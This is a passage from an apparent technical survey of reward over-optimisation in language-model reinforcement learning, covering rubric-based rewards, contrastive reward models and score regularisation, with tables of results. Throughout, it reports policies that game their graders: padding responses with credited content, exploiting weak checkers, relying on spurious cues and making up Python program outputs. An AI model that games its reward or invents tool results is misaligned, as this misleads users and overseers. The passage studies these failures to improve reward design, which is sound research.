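| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

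The cleanest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, because the procedure and the number of examples are the same. The great pair made the rubric better at ranking strong responses and slightly worse at ranking weak ones, and the policy's win rate rose by 3 to 4 points in all three domains, as the theorem would predict. Using more diverse pairs raised the win rates again, even though agreement on strong pairs fell slightly, so accuracy on strong responses may not explain the whole improvement.

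Zhang and colleagues also extended training in health and finance. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined on a single pair, the policy's performance peaked early and then declined rapidly. The rubrics from four great and diverse pairs preserved its gains for much longer and delayed over-optimisation until late in training.

These experiments kept the policy and the training method the same, so they give stronger evidence than the correlations do that a better grader causes better results. But they don't isolate the effect of discrimination, because a criterion such as the one about urgent imaging also contains medical knowledge from Gemini's responses, which the policy can learn by training on it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, a deliberate choice to keep the training and test preferences the same. HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors, gives some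 independent support, with scores of 0.291 for one good pair, 0.316 for one great pair and 0.351 for four diverse pairs.

### When the policy exploits the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the rubric fixed and varied the model that applies it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to check the criteria, with otherwise identical settings. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same criteria for comparison.

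At regular intervals, they measured the share, by weight, of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker checker, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy with the weaker checker peaked at training step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy with the stronger checker was still improving at the end. They ran each configuration only once, but the panel's verdicts followed the same pattern for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

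The two checkers made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, but the weaker checker made about seven times as many. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that were only implied, or accepted something that was on topic but not specific enough.

Using a stronger checker didn't fix the problems with the rubrics. In the medical run with that checker, the panel preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

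Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because the rubrics mostly reward the presence of content, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while only 8.6% went to criteria that required claims to be true or ruled something out. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. As Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence is correlational because they didn't train on reweighted rubrics.

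These results are compatible with the gains in *Chasing the Tail*. Zhang and colleagues started from a base model that won only about 5% of its comparisons, so almost any sensible rubric could improve it. Mahmoud and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so padding could harm it more. Refining criteria using great responses might worsen the imbalance if most of the new criteria reward additional content.

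*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with and without a known grading bias, which gives more direct evidence that a grading flaw causes harm. A bias towards certain wording lowered the policy's score from 33.3 to 27.3 on an instruction-following test and from 47.4 to 44.4 on HealthBench. Scores on a general chat benchmark barely changed, so a broad evaluation could have missed the damage. In two other settings the policy never found the bias, probably because the rewarded behaviour was too rare in its outputs.

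In mathematics, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) made the grading finer by assigning rubric rewards to individual steps instead of whole solutions. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 85.2%. The number of correct answers reached through wrong steps fell from two with whole-solution rewards to none with step rewards. A difference of two solutions could be chance, and the comparison measures reasoning quality at one point in training, not how long the policy can train before it starts to exploit the rubric.

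## Training a reward model's representations by contrast

Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, came closer than the rubric experiments to isolating the effect of finer discrimination. They trained two reward models from the same language model on the same pairs of right and wrong solutions, one with only the ordinary ranking loss and the other with an added loss that acts directly on the hidden states. They compared the two at scoring solutions, choosing among samples and training a policy, then trained the policy for longer to look for reward hacking.

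The reward model trained with the extra loss did better on all three tasks. The policy didn't visibly exploit either reward model, so the search for hacking was largely inconclusive.

### The contrastive loss

An ordinary reward model learns only from the score it gives at the last token. The extra loss also trains the hidden states of tokens in the middle of a solution. For each pair of solutions to the same problem, training does the following:

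1. Pick two tokens at random from the correct solution, with hidden states $h_i$ for the earlier and $h_j$ for the later.
2. Pick another token from the correct solution, with hidden state $h_m$, and any token from the wrong solution, with hidden state $h'_n$.
3. Adjust the model to make $h_i$ and $h_j$ more similar and $h_m$ and $h'_n$ less similar.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The loss is

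$$\mathcal L^{C} = -\log\sigma\big(\cos(h_i,h_j)\big)-\log\Big(1-\sigma\big(\cos(h_m,h'_n)\big)\Big).$$

The paper prints this without the minus signs, but minimising that version would do the opposite of what its text describes. The full loss adds the contrastive term to the Bradley–Terry ranking loss $\mathcal L^R$:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L^{R} + \lambda\,\mathcal L^{C},\qquad \lambda = 0.5 .$$

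Nath and colleagues also tried $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.9, and chose 0.5 because training was most stable there.

In the cookie problem, solution A correctly computes 8 × 12 = 96 and reaches 6, while solution B computes 8 × 10 = 80 and reaches 5. Real hidden states here have 4,096 numbers, but two are enough for an illustration with invented values:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
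| Hidden state at A's "96" | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Hidden state at A's final "6" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden state at B's "80" | (0.60, 0.80) | (0, 1) |
| Similarity of A's "96" and A's "6" | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Similarity of A's "96" and B's "80" | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Contrastive loss | 1.66 | 1.17 |

Before training, the representation of the token "96" is closer to that of the wrong solution than to that of the end of its own solution. Training reverses this order. If A's score is also two points higher than B's, the ranking loss is 0.13 and the full loss is 0.13 + 0.5 × 1.17, or about 0.71.

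After training, the same kind of similarity gives a running estimate of how a solution is going. Nath and colleagues average the last token's hidden state over all the correct training solutions and call this average the goal state, $h_g$. The Q-value of any token is then

$$Q_t=\cos(h_t,h_g).$$

In reinforcement learning, a Q-value is the future reward expected after an action, which here means writing a token. If the goal state in the example is (1, 0), training raises the Q-value of A's "96" from 0.80 to 0.96 and lowers that of B's "80" from 0.60 to 0. Because the same goal state serves every problem, it can only represent what the endings of correct solutions have in common, not the answer to any particular problem.

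Although the labels apply to whole solutions, the Q-value gives information about individual steps. Solutions A and B both begin with "4 × 2 = 8 dozen", and a model that reads from left to right produces the same hidden states for both openings. The loss therefore pushes those states in opposite directions, and where they end up depends on how often that opening leads to a right answer.

The Q-value isn't a probability, though. If the loss used an unrestricted function instead of the cosine, it would be lowest when that function equalled the log-odds that the later token came from a correct solution. A cosine can't exceed 1, so it can express odds of at most $e$ to 1, about 2.7 to 1.

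### Scoring correct and incorrect solutions

The training data were 257,584 pairs of solutions to 12,518 problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. Mixtral-8x7B wrote the solutions, which mix reasoning with Python code. Both reward models started from a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama that its developers had trained to solve such problems with Python. The same CodeLlama model later served as the policy.

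To measure discrimination, Nath and colleagues had CodeLlama write one solution to each test problem and calculated the AUROC of the scores. The last five test sets share no problems with the training data. In the last column, the tokens used as goals in training come from randomly chosen solutions, possibly to other problems.

| Test set | Standard | Contrastive | Contrastive, random goals |
|---|---|---|---|
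| GSM8K | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.626 |
| Algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.832 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| ASDiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| MAWPS | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.760 |
| SVAMP | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.802 |

The contrastive model scores higher on all seven benchmarks. The smaller gains could be noise, particularly on Algebra222, which has only 222 problems, but the gains on MATH and SVAMP are too large to be noise. But Nath and colleagues trained only one reward model of each kind, so the results don't show how much the scores vary between random seeds.

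With random goals, nearly all the benefit disappears, and the model scores an average of 0.03 lower than the standard one on the unfamiliar test sets. A model can separate solutions to different problems by topic alone, but to separate a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, it has to represent some difference between the two solutions.

Another ablation suggests that the intermediate tokens matter. When Nath and colleagues drew both the earlier and the later token from the last tenth of the solution, the AUROC on MATH fell from 0.708 to 0.643. When they restricted only the later token to the last tenth, it was 0.696. The contrastive model was also generally better at scoring unfinished solutions. Its AUROC rose fairly steadily as more of the solution was available, whereas the standard model's fluctuated.

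The contrastive loss may mostly make existing information easier to read. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) took hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no contrastive training, as it solved MATH problems. The paper averaged the states over each solution and reduced the average to 50 numbers. A linear classifier using these numbers identified correct and incorrect solutions with about 80% accuracy, whichever layer the states came from. A standard reward model that reaches only 0.618 on MATH therefore probably leaves much of the available information unused, although the models and measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

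When AUROC is calculated with one solution per problem, it compares solutions to different problems. A reward model can therefore improve its AUROC by recognising which problems are easy, even though this doesn't help it choose among solutions to the same problem.

### Choosing from 50 samples

Nath and colleagues also ranked 50 solutions to each problem, which removes this weakness. On MATH, 40.2% of the samples were correct. The standard model's top-ranked solution was correct 43.8% of the time, and the contrastive model's 51.7%. Contrastive training therefore roughly tripled the improvement over a random pick.

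They report the share of correct solutions among the top 1, 5, 10 and 25. Subtracting each group from the next gives the share at different ranks, which shows where on the scale the two models differ:

| Rank among 50 | MATH, standard | MATH, contrastive | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | 51.7% | 80.8% | 84.6% |
| 2–5 | 46.3% | 51.0% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| 6–10 | 48.0% | 49.5% | 82.3% | 83.1% |
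| 11–25 | 45.6% | 44.8% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| 26–50 | 34.3% | 33.4% | 68.7% | 68.0% |

The two reward models are nearly the same in the lower ranks but differ at the top, where selection depends on them most. On MATH problems, the solution that the standard model ranks first is less likely to be correct than those it ranks sixth to tenth. The contrastive model does not have this reversal.

These shares also give an approximate best-of-$n$ curve. The standard model would reach about 46% accuracy on MATH when choosing from a random five of the 50 samples, compared with 43.8% when choosing from all 50. The contrastive model would improve from about 48% with five samples to 51.7% with 50. The standard model is therefore past its peak by $n=50$, while the contrastive model is still improving. This conclusion is not in the paper, but the comparison is the study's best evidence that contrastive training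 reduces over-optimisation. It covers only one reward model of each kind and at most 50 samples. The contrastive model's share is also almost flat over the first ten ranks, so its peak may not be far beyond 50.

Even the contrastive model's top choice did worse on MATH than a plain majority vote over the 50 answers, which was right 55.6% of the time. On GSM8K the two were nearly equal, at 84.6% and 84.8%. The scores were more useful for selecting which solutions to include in a vote. On MATH, a vote among the contrastive model's top five reached 59.7%, while a vote among the standard model's top five got 54.0%, below the plain majority vote. Cobbe and colleagues had also found that it helped to restrict the vote to a few high-scoring solutions.

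### Filtering and steering with Q-values

The Q-values can remove bad solutions before they are finished. Nath and colleagues discarded every solution in which any token had a Q-value below zero and took a majority vote among the rest:

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of vote, all 50 | 84.8% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy of vote, filtered | 86.0% | 59.6% |
| Correct among all samples | 74.9% | 40.2% |
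| Correct among remaining samples | 84.0% | 52.0% |
| Samples discarded | 35.9% | 65.6% |
| Tokens saved | 25.5% | 55.6% |

The accuracy is nearly the same as when voting among the top five solutions by reward score, so the Q-value seems to add little to that score. Its advantage is that a system could stop writing a solution as soon as the value turns negative. The figures for tokens saved assume that the system does this, but they leave out the compute needed to run the reward model, which is as large as the policy, on every token.

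In one example, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 per dozen, and the solution mistakenly multiplies the price per dozen by 12. The Q-value drops at that line. Scale AI, where the researchers worked, features this example in its summary of the study and says the method gives continuous feedback that allows early correction. The paper also includes examples in which the Q-values are too noisy to locate the mistake.

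Outside mathematics, contrastive training raised a Llama 3 reward model's accuracy on pairs of helpful and harmless responses from 68.2% to 70.5%. Nath and colleagues then used the model to guide a beam search towards the average representation of 20 highly rated responses. This is the paper's only experiment that directly optimises similarity to the goal state. GPT-4 chose the results over those of a fine-tuned baseline in 54.8% of comparisons for helpfulness and 60.8% for complexity. The search may partly have favoured length. One printed response, about the 2008 financial crisis, repeats a claim three times in four sentences.

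### Training a policy with PPO

For reinforcement learning, Nath and colleagues used only the reward model's score for the finished solution, leaving the Q-values to future work. They trained CodeLlama with PPO on 49,815 problems, using the same settings for both reward models. For comparison, they also trained it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a reward model. The table shows accuracy, averaged over four runs for each trained policy:

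| Test set | Before training | DPO | PPO, standard | PPO, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| MATH | 43.6 | 44.8 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| Algebra222 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 70.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| ASDiv | 77.7 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| MAWPS | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| SVAMP | 79.6 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

The policy trained with the standard reward model ended below its starting accuracy on the MATH, ASDiv, MAWPS and SVAMP test sets. The drops on MATH and ASDiv are tiny and could be due to a different test set-up, since the starting figures come from an earlier paper. The drops of 1.9 points on MAWPS and 1.1 on SVAMP are harder to explain that way. The policy trained with the contrastive reward model did not end below its starting accuracy on any test set.

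The contrastive model's lead over the standard one averages 1.7 points, weighted by test set size. This is small compared with its lead when choosing from 50 samples. Nath and colleagues suggest this is because the reward models had learned from Mixtral's solutions and were less accurate on the policy's own. The four runs used different random seeds for PPO but the same two reward models, so the confidence intervals understate the uncertainty about the method.

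The declines under the standard reward model also don't establish reward hacking, because the policy could have lost accuracy on unfamiliar problems by specialising in the training problems. DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, lowered accuracy on all five unfamiliar test sets.

### The five-episode test

Nath and colleagues worried that a policy trained with their method might learn to set up a problem convincingly and then stop. On unfinished GSM8K solutions, the Q-value and the reward score had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99, so a solution that was only likely to succeed could score nearly as well as one that had succeeded.

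The high correlation follows from the design. With a linear reward head, the score is $w^\top h + b$, and the Q-value is $h_g^\top h$ divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Each measures how far the same hidden state $h$ points in a fixed direction, which is $w$ for the score and $h_g$ for the Q-value. These directions should be similar, because the ranking loss trains $w$ to separate the final hidden states of correct and wrong solutions, and $h_g$ is the average final hidden state of correct ones. The Q-value therefore can't serve as an independent check on the reward, since text that wrongly scores high on one will usually score high on the other.

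To loosen the link, they replaced the linear head with a small three-layer neural network followed by a linear layer. The correlation fell to between 0.87 and 0.92. The AUROC fell slightly on five test sets but stayed above the standard model's on all seven. The lower correlation doesn't show that the risk is smaller, since the new head could still score unfinished solutions highly. Researchers could test this directly by cutting correct solutions short and comparing their scores with those of the complete versions.

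They did test whether hacking appears when training continues. They trained one policy with each reward model for five episodes (passes through the training problems) instead of one, and tracked the reward, the length of the responses and the accuracy. These are the averages of the seven accuracies after each episode:

| Episode | Standard | Contrastive | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 1.6 |
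| 2 | 72.6 | 73.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 1.3 |

Nath and colleagues conclude that training is fairly stable and that the policy does not game the reward in practice. The table supports this for the training they did, but it can't show that contrastive training prevented hacking, because the policy trained with the standard reward model held up too. If the contrastive model had prevented hacking that the standard one allowed, its lead should have grown as the other policy declined, but the lead was there after the first episode and never grew.

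More likely, the optimisation was too weak to expose flaws in either reward model. Nath and colleagues point to the low learning rate, $3\times10^{-6}$, which is typical of this kind of training. The run wasn't especially short, since its five episodes came to nearly 500 rounds of 512 solutions each. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained on step scores collapsed within 100 training steps, but it started out able to solve almost none of its problems, while CodeLlama could already solve most of the easier ones.

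The KL penalty probably constrained the policy less than it seems. Its coefficient started at 0.02, and the training normalised the rewards, which usually gives them a standard deviation of about 1. With these values, if one solution scores a standard deviation higher than another, the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{50}$ compared with the reference policy. That optimal policy would produce almost entirely the highest-scoring solutions. If the trained policy did not exploit the reward model, it was because training ended long before the policy reached this optimum.

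The training objective also included a term, with a weight of 0.05, that kept training the policy to imitate the correct solutions in the reward model's data. This term would have pulled the policy back if it drifted towards text that earned reward without solving the problem. It could also account for part of the accuracy gain with both reward models.

Both reward models were trained on another model's solutions rather than this policy's, which should have made them easier to hack. Nath and colleagues recommend retraining the reward model on the policy's new solutions as further protection, but they didn't test this.

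The earlier *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) added a different contrastive loss to reward models for dialogue. In PPO without a KL penalty, these models gave more stable rewards than an ordinary reward model. However, stable rewards are only weak evidence against hacking, because a policy that exploits the reward model can also earn a steady reward.

### A second team's results

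Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, using a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as both reward model and policy. They used the pairs that Nath's team released and the same settings for the contrastive loss. They needed a baseline for their own method, so they had no particular reason to make the contrastive model look good. Pair accuracy in the table is the share of pairs in which the correct solution scores higher. All figures are averages of three runs.

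| Test set | Pair accuracy, standard | Pair accuracy, contrastive | Policy before PPO | After PPO, standard | After PPO, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.5 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 85.5 | 89.4 |
| MATH | 60.2 | 56.2 | 53.3 | 50.1 | 55.6 |
| Algebra222 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 89.6 | 95.1 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.8 | 64.4 | 54.5 | 50.3 | 70.1 |
| ASDiv | 90.5 | 89.5 | 82.4 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| MAWPS | 91.5 | 89.1 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 95.9 |
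| SVAMP | 88.6 | 86.4 | 88.6 | 92.1 | 92.9 |
| Average | 78.7 | 78.2 | 76.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

The gain in discrimination mostly disappeared. The contrastive model discriminated better on only two of the seven test sets, and on MATH, where the original gain was largest, it was 4 points worse. Yet it produced a better policy on every test set, by an average of 5 points.

Two reward models with nearly the same average accuracy on held-out pairs led to clearly different policies. Like the paraphrase experiment, this is some evidence against the guess by Gao, Schulman and Hilton about equal held-out loss, but accuracy is again only a proxy for the loss. For the five unfamiliar test sets, the pairs also contained CodeLlama's solutions, while the policy was Qwen, so the contrastive model may have been more accurate on the solutions that Qwen wrote.

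More than half of the total lead comes from GSM-Hard, which puts very large numbers into GSM8K problems. Without GSM-Hard, the average lead is 2.8 points, close to what the original study found. One reason may be that the policy trained with the standard reward model made up the output of its Python programs, which would do the most damage when the arithmetic is too hard to do without running the code. It did this in both mathematics examples that Yang and colleagues print, although the programs themselves were sound. One program searched for the smallest value of $A(B-C)$ using 4, 5 and 6, and the policy gave the output as −22 instead of −10. Two examples can't show how common this was.

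This run shows some over-optimisation, which the original didn't. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy declined noticeably during PPO, to varying degrees, with all the baseline reward models, including the contrastive one. The policy trained with the contrastive model still finished well above its starting point. The learning rate was $5\times10^{-7}$, a sixth of the original run's, so a low learning rate doesn't by itself prevent over-optimisation. In the $A(B-C)$ example, the policy trained with the contrastive model correctly answered −10 and then continued with an unrelated exercise about constant functions. Accuracy figures don't reveal this kind of failure, because the answer is still marked correct.

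Yang and colleagues also tested how the scores respond to changes in the final answer. When they replaced the final answer in a correct solution with a wrong one, the standard model lowered its score 65.0% of the time and the contrastive model 70.1%, so even the contrastive model failed to penalise about 30% of the wrong answers. When they replaced a wrong answer with the right one, the standard model raised its score 63.7% of the time and the contrastive model 70.9%. The first edit is the better test, because a reward model that assessed reasoning would have little reason to raise its score for a right answer that doesn't follow from the working.

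In another test, on dialogue, the training data contained a misleading cue. The phrase "Sure, here is the response:" came before 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. On test pairs where the phrase appeared at random, training on this data instead of clean data lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.4 points and the contrastive model's by 8.9 points. The contrastive loss gives only slight protection because it uses the same pairs as the ranking loss. Any feature that is more common in correct solutions than in wrong ones helps to reduce the contrastive loss, even if the feature has nothing to do with correctness. Other training methods try to keep such features out of the part of the hidden state that determines the score.

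### A test that would discriminate

A test of whether contrastive training makes a reward model harder to exploit has to optimise the policy hard enough that at least the standard reward model fails. The experiment could drop the KL penalty and the imitation term and raise the learning rate until the reward rises without a matching rise in checked accuracy. Plotting accuracy against divergence from the starting policy would then show whether accuracy peaks later or higher with the contrastive model. Training several reward models of each kind with different seeds would show whether the difference exceeds the variation between seeds.

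A later peak alone wouldn't prove that the representation matters beyond its effect on accuracy. Testing this requires a standard and a contrastive model with the same held-out loss on the policy's own solutions, which the experimenter could achieve by training the contrastive model on less data. If the two peak at the same point, contrastive training helps only by making the reward model more accurate. If the contrastive model still peaks later, its representation gives some further protection.

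The model with random goals would make a useful third arm because it has the same extra loss but almost none of the gain in discrimination. If it resisted exploitation as well as the full method, the benefit would come from restricting the hidden states in general, not from separating right solutions from wrong ones.

A version of the experiment without reinforcement learning would take less compute. Nath's team ranked $n=50$ solutions per problem, and ranking several thousand would show where the contrastive model's accuracy starts to fall. The standard model's accuracy on MATH seems to peak before $n=50$, so the difference between the two models should be easy to measure.

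### Contrast in the policy's own training

Some later work applies contrast during reinforcement learning itself. In *Augmenting Large Reasoning Models with Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Shah, Wang and Yan built on Nath's method and tried rewarding the policy for intermediate progress, which Nath had left for later work. Their task was Countdown, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 8 from 3, 5, 2 and 6 with (6 − 2) × (5 − 3). They trained policies using GRPO with a reward based on checking the final result, both with and without extra feedback from a contrastive critic, a separate model that estimates whether the remaining numbers can still reach the target.

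The critic lowered the success rate from about 80% to 70% with Qwen2.5-7B and from about 75% to 63% with Llama-3.1-8B, although Llama did slightly better with the critic in the first half of training. When a program that searched all the possibilities replaced the critic, Qwen reached 90%. Accurate feedback on intermediate steps was therefore useful, and Shah and colleagues blame the decline on noise in the learned critic. They don't report whether the policies exploited particular errors.

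Their critic was a network of under a million parameters that processed only the numbers, because language-model critics had been too slow or had learned nothing useful. It is therefore a weak test of Nath's method, but an earlier version shows that a contrastive loss can fall while the representation remains almost useless for judging progress. That version received the original four numbers as well as the current ones, and it had to match them with a later state from the same solution. It largely ignored the current numbers, and when Shah and colleagues plotted its representations of the goals, they found that it had mostly sorted the goals into odd and even. The representation became more informative when they removed the original numbers and always used the final target as the goal.

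Two methods apply the idea to the policy's hidden states and use an answer check to decide which solutions are correct. *CLIPO* (2026) adds a contrastive reward that brings correct solutions closer together in a learned representation. Correct and incorrect solutions were mixed before training, and the correct ones formed clusters afterwards. *Right Makes Might* (2026) compares the hidden states of correct solutions to the same problem. These states differ widely during the reasoning but become similar, though not identical, at one token. The method adds a loss that increases their similarity at that token.

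Neither method needs a separate reward model, so the policy has no learned correctness score to exploit. But both methods inherit the false positives of the answer check. In the cookie problem, they would train the policy to represent the nonsensical solution C more like the sound solution A.

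## Constraining hidden states while a reward model is trained

Contrastive training adds a loss that moves particular hidden states together or apart. Two other methods limit how the ordinary ranking loss changes the hidden states. One penalises extreme scores, which should keep the states of chosen and rejected responses from drifting too far apart. The other keeps training the reward model to generate text while it learns to score, so that it retains more of what it learned earlier. Both reduced over-optimisation in general dialogue. In mathematics, researchers appear to have tested them only on benchmarks, with mixed results, and not by training a policy.

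### Direction and length

Leaving out the constant, the score from a linear reward head depends on the lengths of the weight vector $w$ and the hidden state $h$, and on the angle $\psi$ between them:

$$r = w^\top h = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\psi$$

A score can rise because the hidden state turns towards $w$ or because it gets longer. Here are three invented hidden states, with $w=(1,0)$:

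| Solution | Hidden state | Length | Cosine with $w$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Flawed | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Flawed, longer state | (6, 8) | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |

The last two states point in the same direction, but the longer one scores twice as high and outscores the sound solution. Length also scales negative scores, so doubling a state that scores −3 lowers its score to −6. The contrastive loss in the previous section uses only cosines, so it doesn't directly limit length.

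### How the ranking loss spreads hidden states

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, argue that uneven lengths are the main cause of over-optimisation. Their argument starts from the margin between a chosen and a rejected response:

$$\Delta r = w^\top(h_c-h_r) = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert\cos\psi_\Delta$$

where $\psi_\Delta$ is the angle between $w$ and the difference of the two states. The Bradley–Terry loss falls whenever this margin grows, so training always has something to gain from a wider margin, even when the ranking is already right.

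The head contributes little to this growth. Its gradient has length $\sigma(-\Delta r)\,\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert$, which is small early in training because the two states are close together, and small later because the wide margin shrinks $\sigma(-\Delta r)$. Hong and colleagues trained four language models as reward models, with four random seeds each, and the length of $w$ stayed within about 2% of its starting value of 1. The margin therefore had to grow through the hidden states. The distance between paired states increased throughout training and varied increasingly from pair to pair.

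They also compared the norms of hidden states on familiar data and on data with new prompts or responses. The range of norms shifted on the new data with the ordinary loss but stayed nearly the same with their remedy.

Their plots nevertheless suggest that length matters less than direction. In a Qwen reward model with 3 billion parameters, the hidden states have lengths between about 174 and 186. For a response that scores 3, increasing the state's length from the shortest to the longest adds only 0.2 to the score. Rotating a state of length 180 by about 0.6° is enough to raise its score from 1 to 3, which is roughly the whole range of rewards they plot for a policy trained against this model. The distance between paired states reaches about 40, far more than a length difference of at most 12 could produce.

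An experiment by Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) in *When Distance Distracts* supports the same conclusion. They evened out the scale of the hidden states in a 2-billion-parameter model by putting a normalisation layer before its reward head. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed at 72.25%, but accuracy on its reasoning items, which cover mathematics and code, fell from 75.4% to 73.2%. They didn't optimise a policy against this version, so the experiment didn't measure over-optimisation.

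### A penalty on extreme scores

The remedy that Hong and colleagues propose is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). It adds a penalty with weight $\lambda$ to the ranking loss. For a batch $B$ of pairs, the paper prints the penalty as

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BSR}}=\Big(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big(r_{i,c}+r_{i,r}\big)\Big)^2 ,$$

which is the square of the average score. This version would not prevent extreme scores. If a batch contains one pair scored 10 and −10 and another scored 1 and −1, the average is zero and so is the penalty. But the gradient given in the paper is proportional to each response's own score, which fits a different penalty, the average of the squared scores:

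$$\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big(r_{i,c}^2+r_{i,r}^2\big)$$

For the same batch this comes to 50.5, nearly all from the extreme pair. The second formula matches the paper's description of the method, so anyone reproducing the results should check the released code. Under either formula, the penalty acts on scores and not directly on the lengths of the hidden states, so training can reduce it by changing their direction as well as by shortening them.

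To test generalisation, Hong and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold measure. It labelled 51,200 pairs of responses to general prompts, written by 17 language models. They then tested the trained reward models at four levels of unfamiliarity. On the first level, they measured the share of pairs ranked correctly. On the others, they used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

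| Loss | Same prompts and writers (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New writers (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking loss | 0.850 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| Stops rewarding wide margins | 0.849 | 0.698 | 0.578 | 0.569 |
| Divides by the size of the scores | 0.827 | 0.661 | 0.530 | 0.528 |
| Pushes scores further apart | 0.845 | 0.686 | 0.560 | 0.556 |
| BSR | 0.854 | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.611 |

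Pushing the scores further apart made the model worse, as the hypothesis predicts. Across four models and four levels, BSR beat the ordinary loss in 15 of 16 comparisons, but the gains were small. The largest was 0.024 in τ, or about one more pair in the right order per hundred.

BSR also did little to close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar responses. On new prompts, switching to responses from new writers lowered τ by an average of 0.106 with the ordinary loss and 0.102 with BSR. The penalty thus made the reward models slightly more accurate in general, but did little to reduce the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar responses, the kind a policy produces as training changes it.

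### Less reliance on style, but no gain in mathematics

Hong and colleagues next trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model with BSR on 80,000 higher-quality pairs. They compared it with Skywork-Reward, a published model that another team had trained on the same data with the ordinary loss. Style favours the wrong response in RM-Bench's hard comparisons and the right response in its easy ones.

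| Weight of penalty | Mathematics | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Skywork-Reward) | 62.1 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 61.4 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 61.2 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 60.1 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

A stronger penalty made the scores depend less on style. This raised accuracy on hard comparisons but lowered it on easy ones by nearly as much, and overall accuracy didn't change. One possible reason for the drop on easy comparisons is that when style and correctness agree, training with the ordinary loss can easily widen the margin by relying on style, and the penalty discourages such wide margins. Relying less on style could still help when a policy is optimised against the reward model, because a policy can change its style more easily than it can improve its reasoning. But accuracy in mathematics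 fell slightly at every step, so there is no sign that the model became better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

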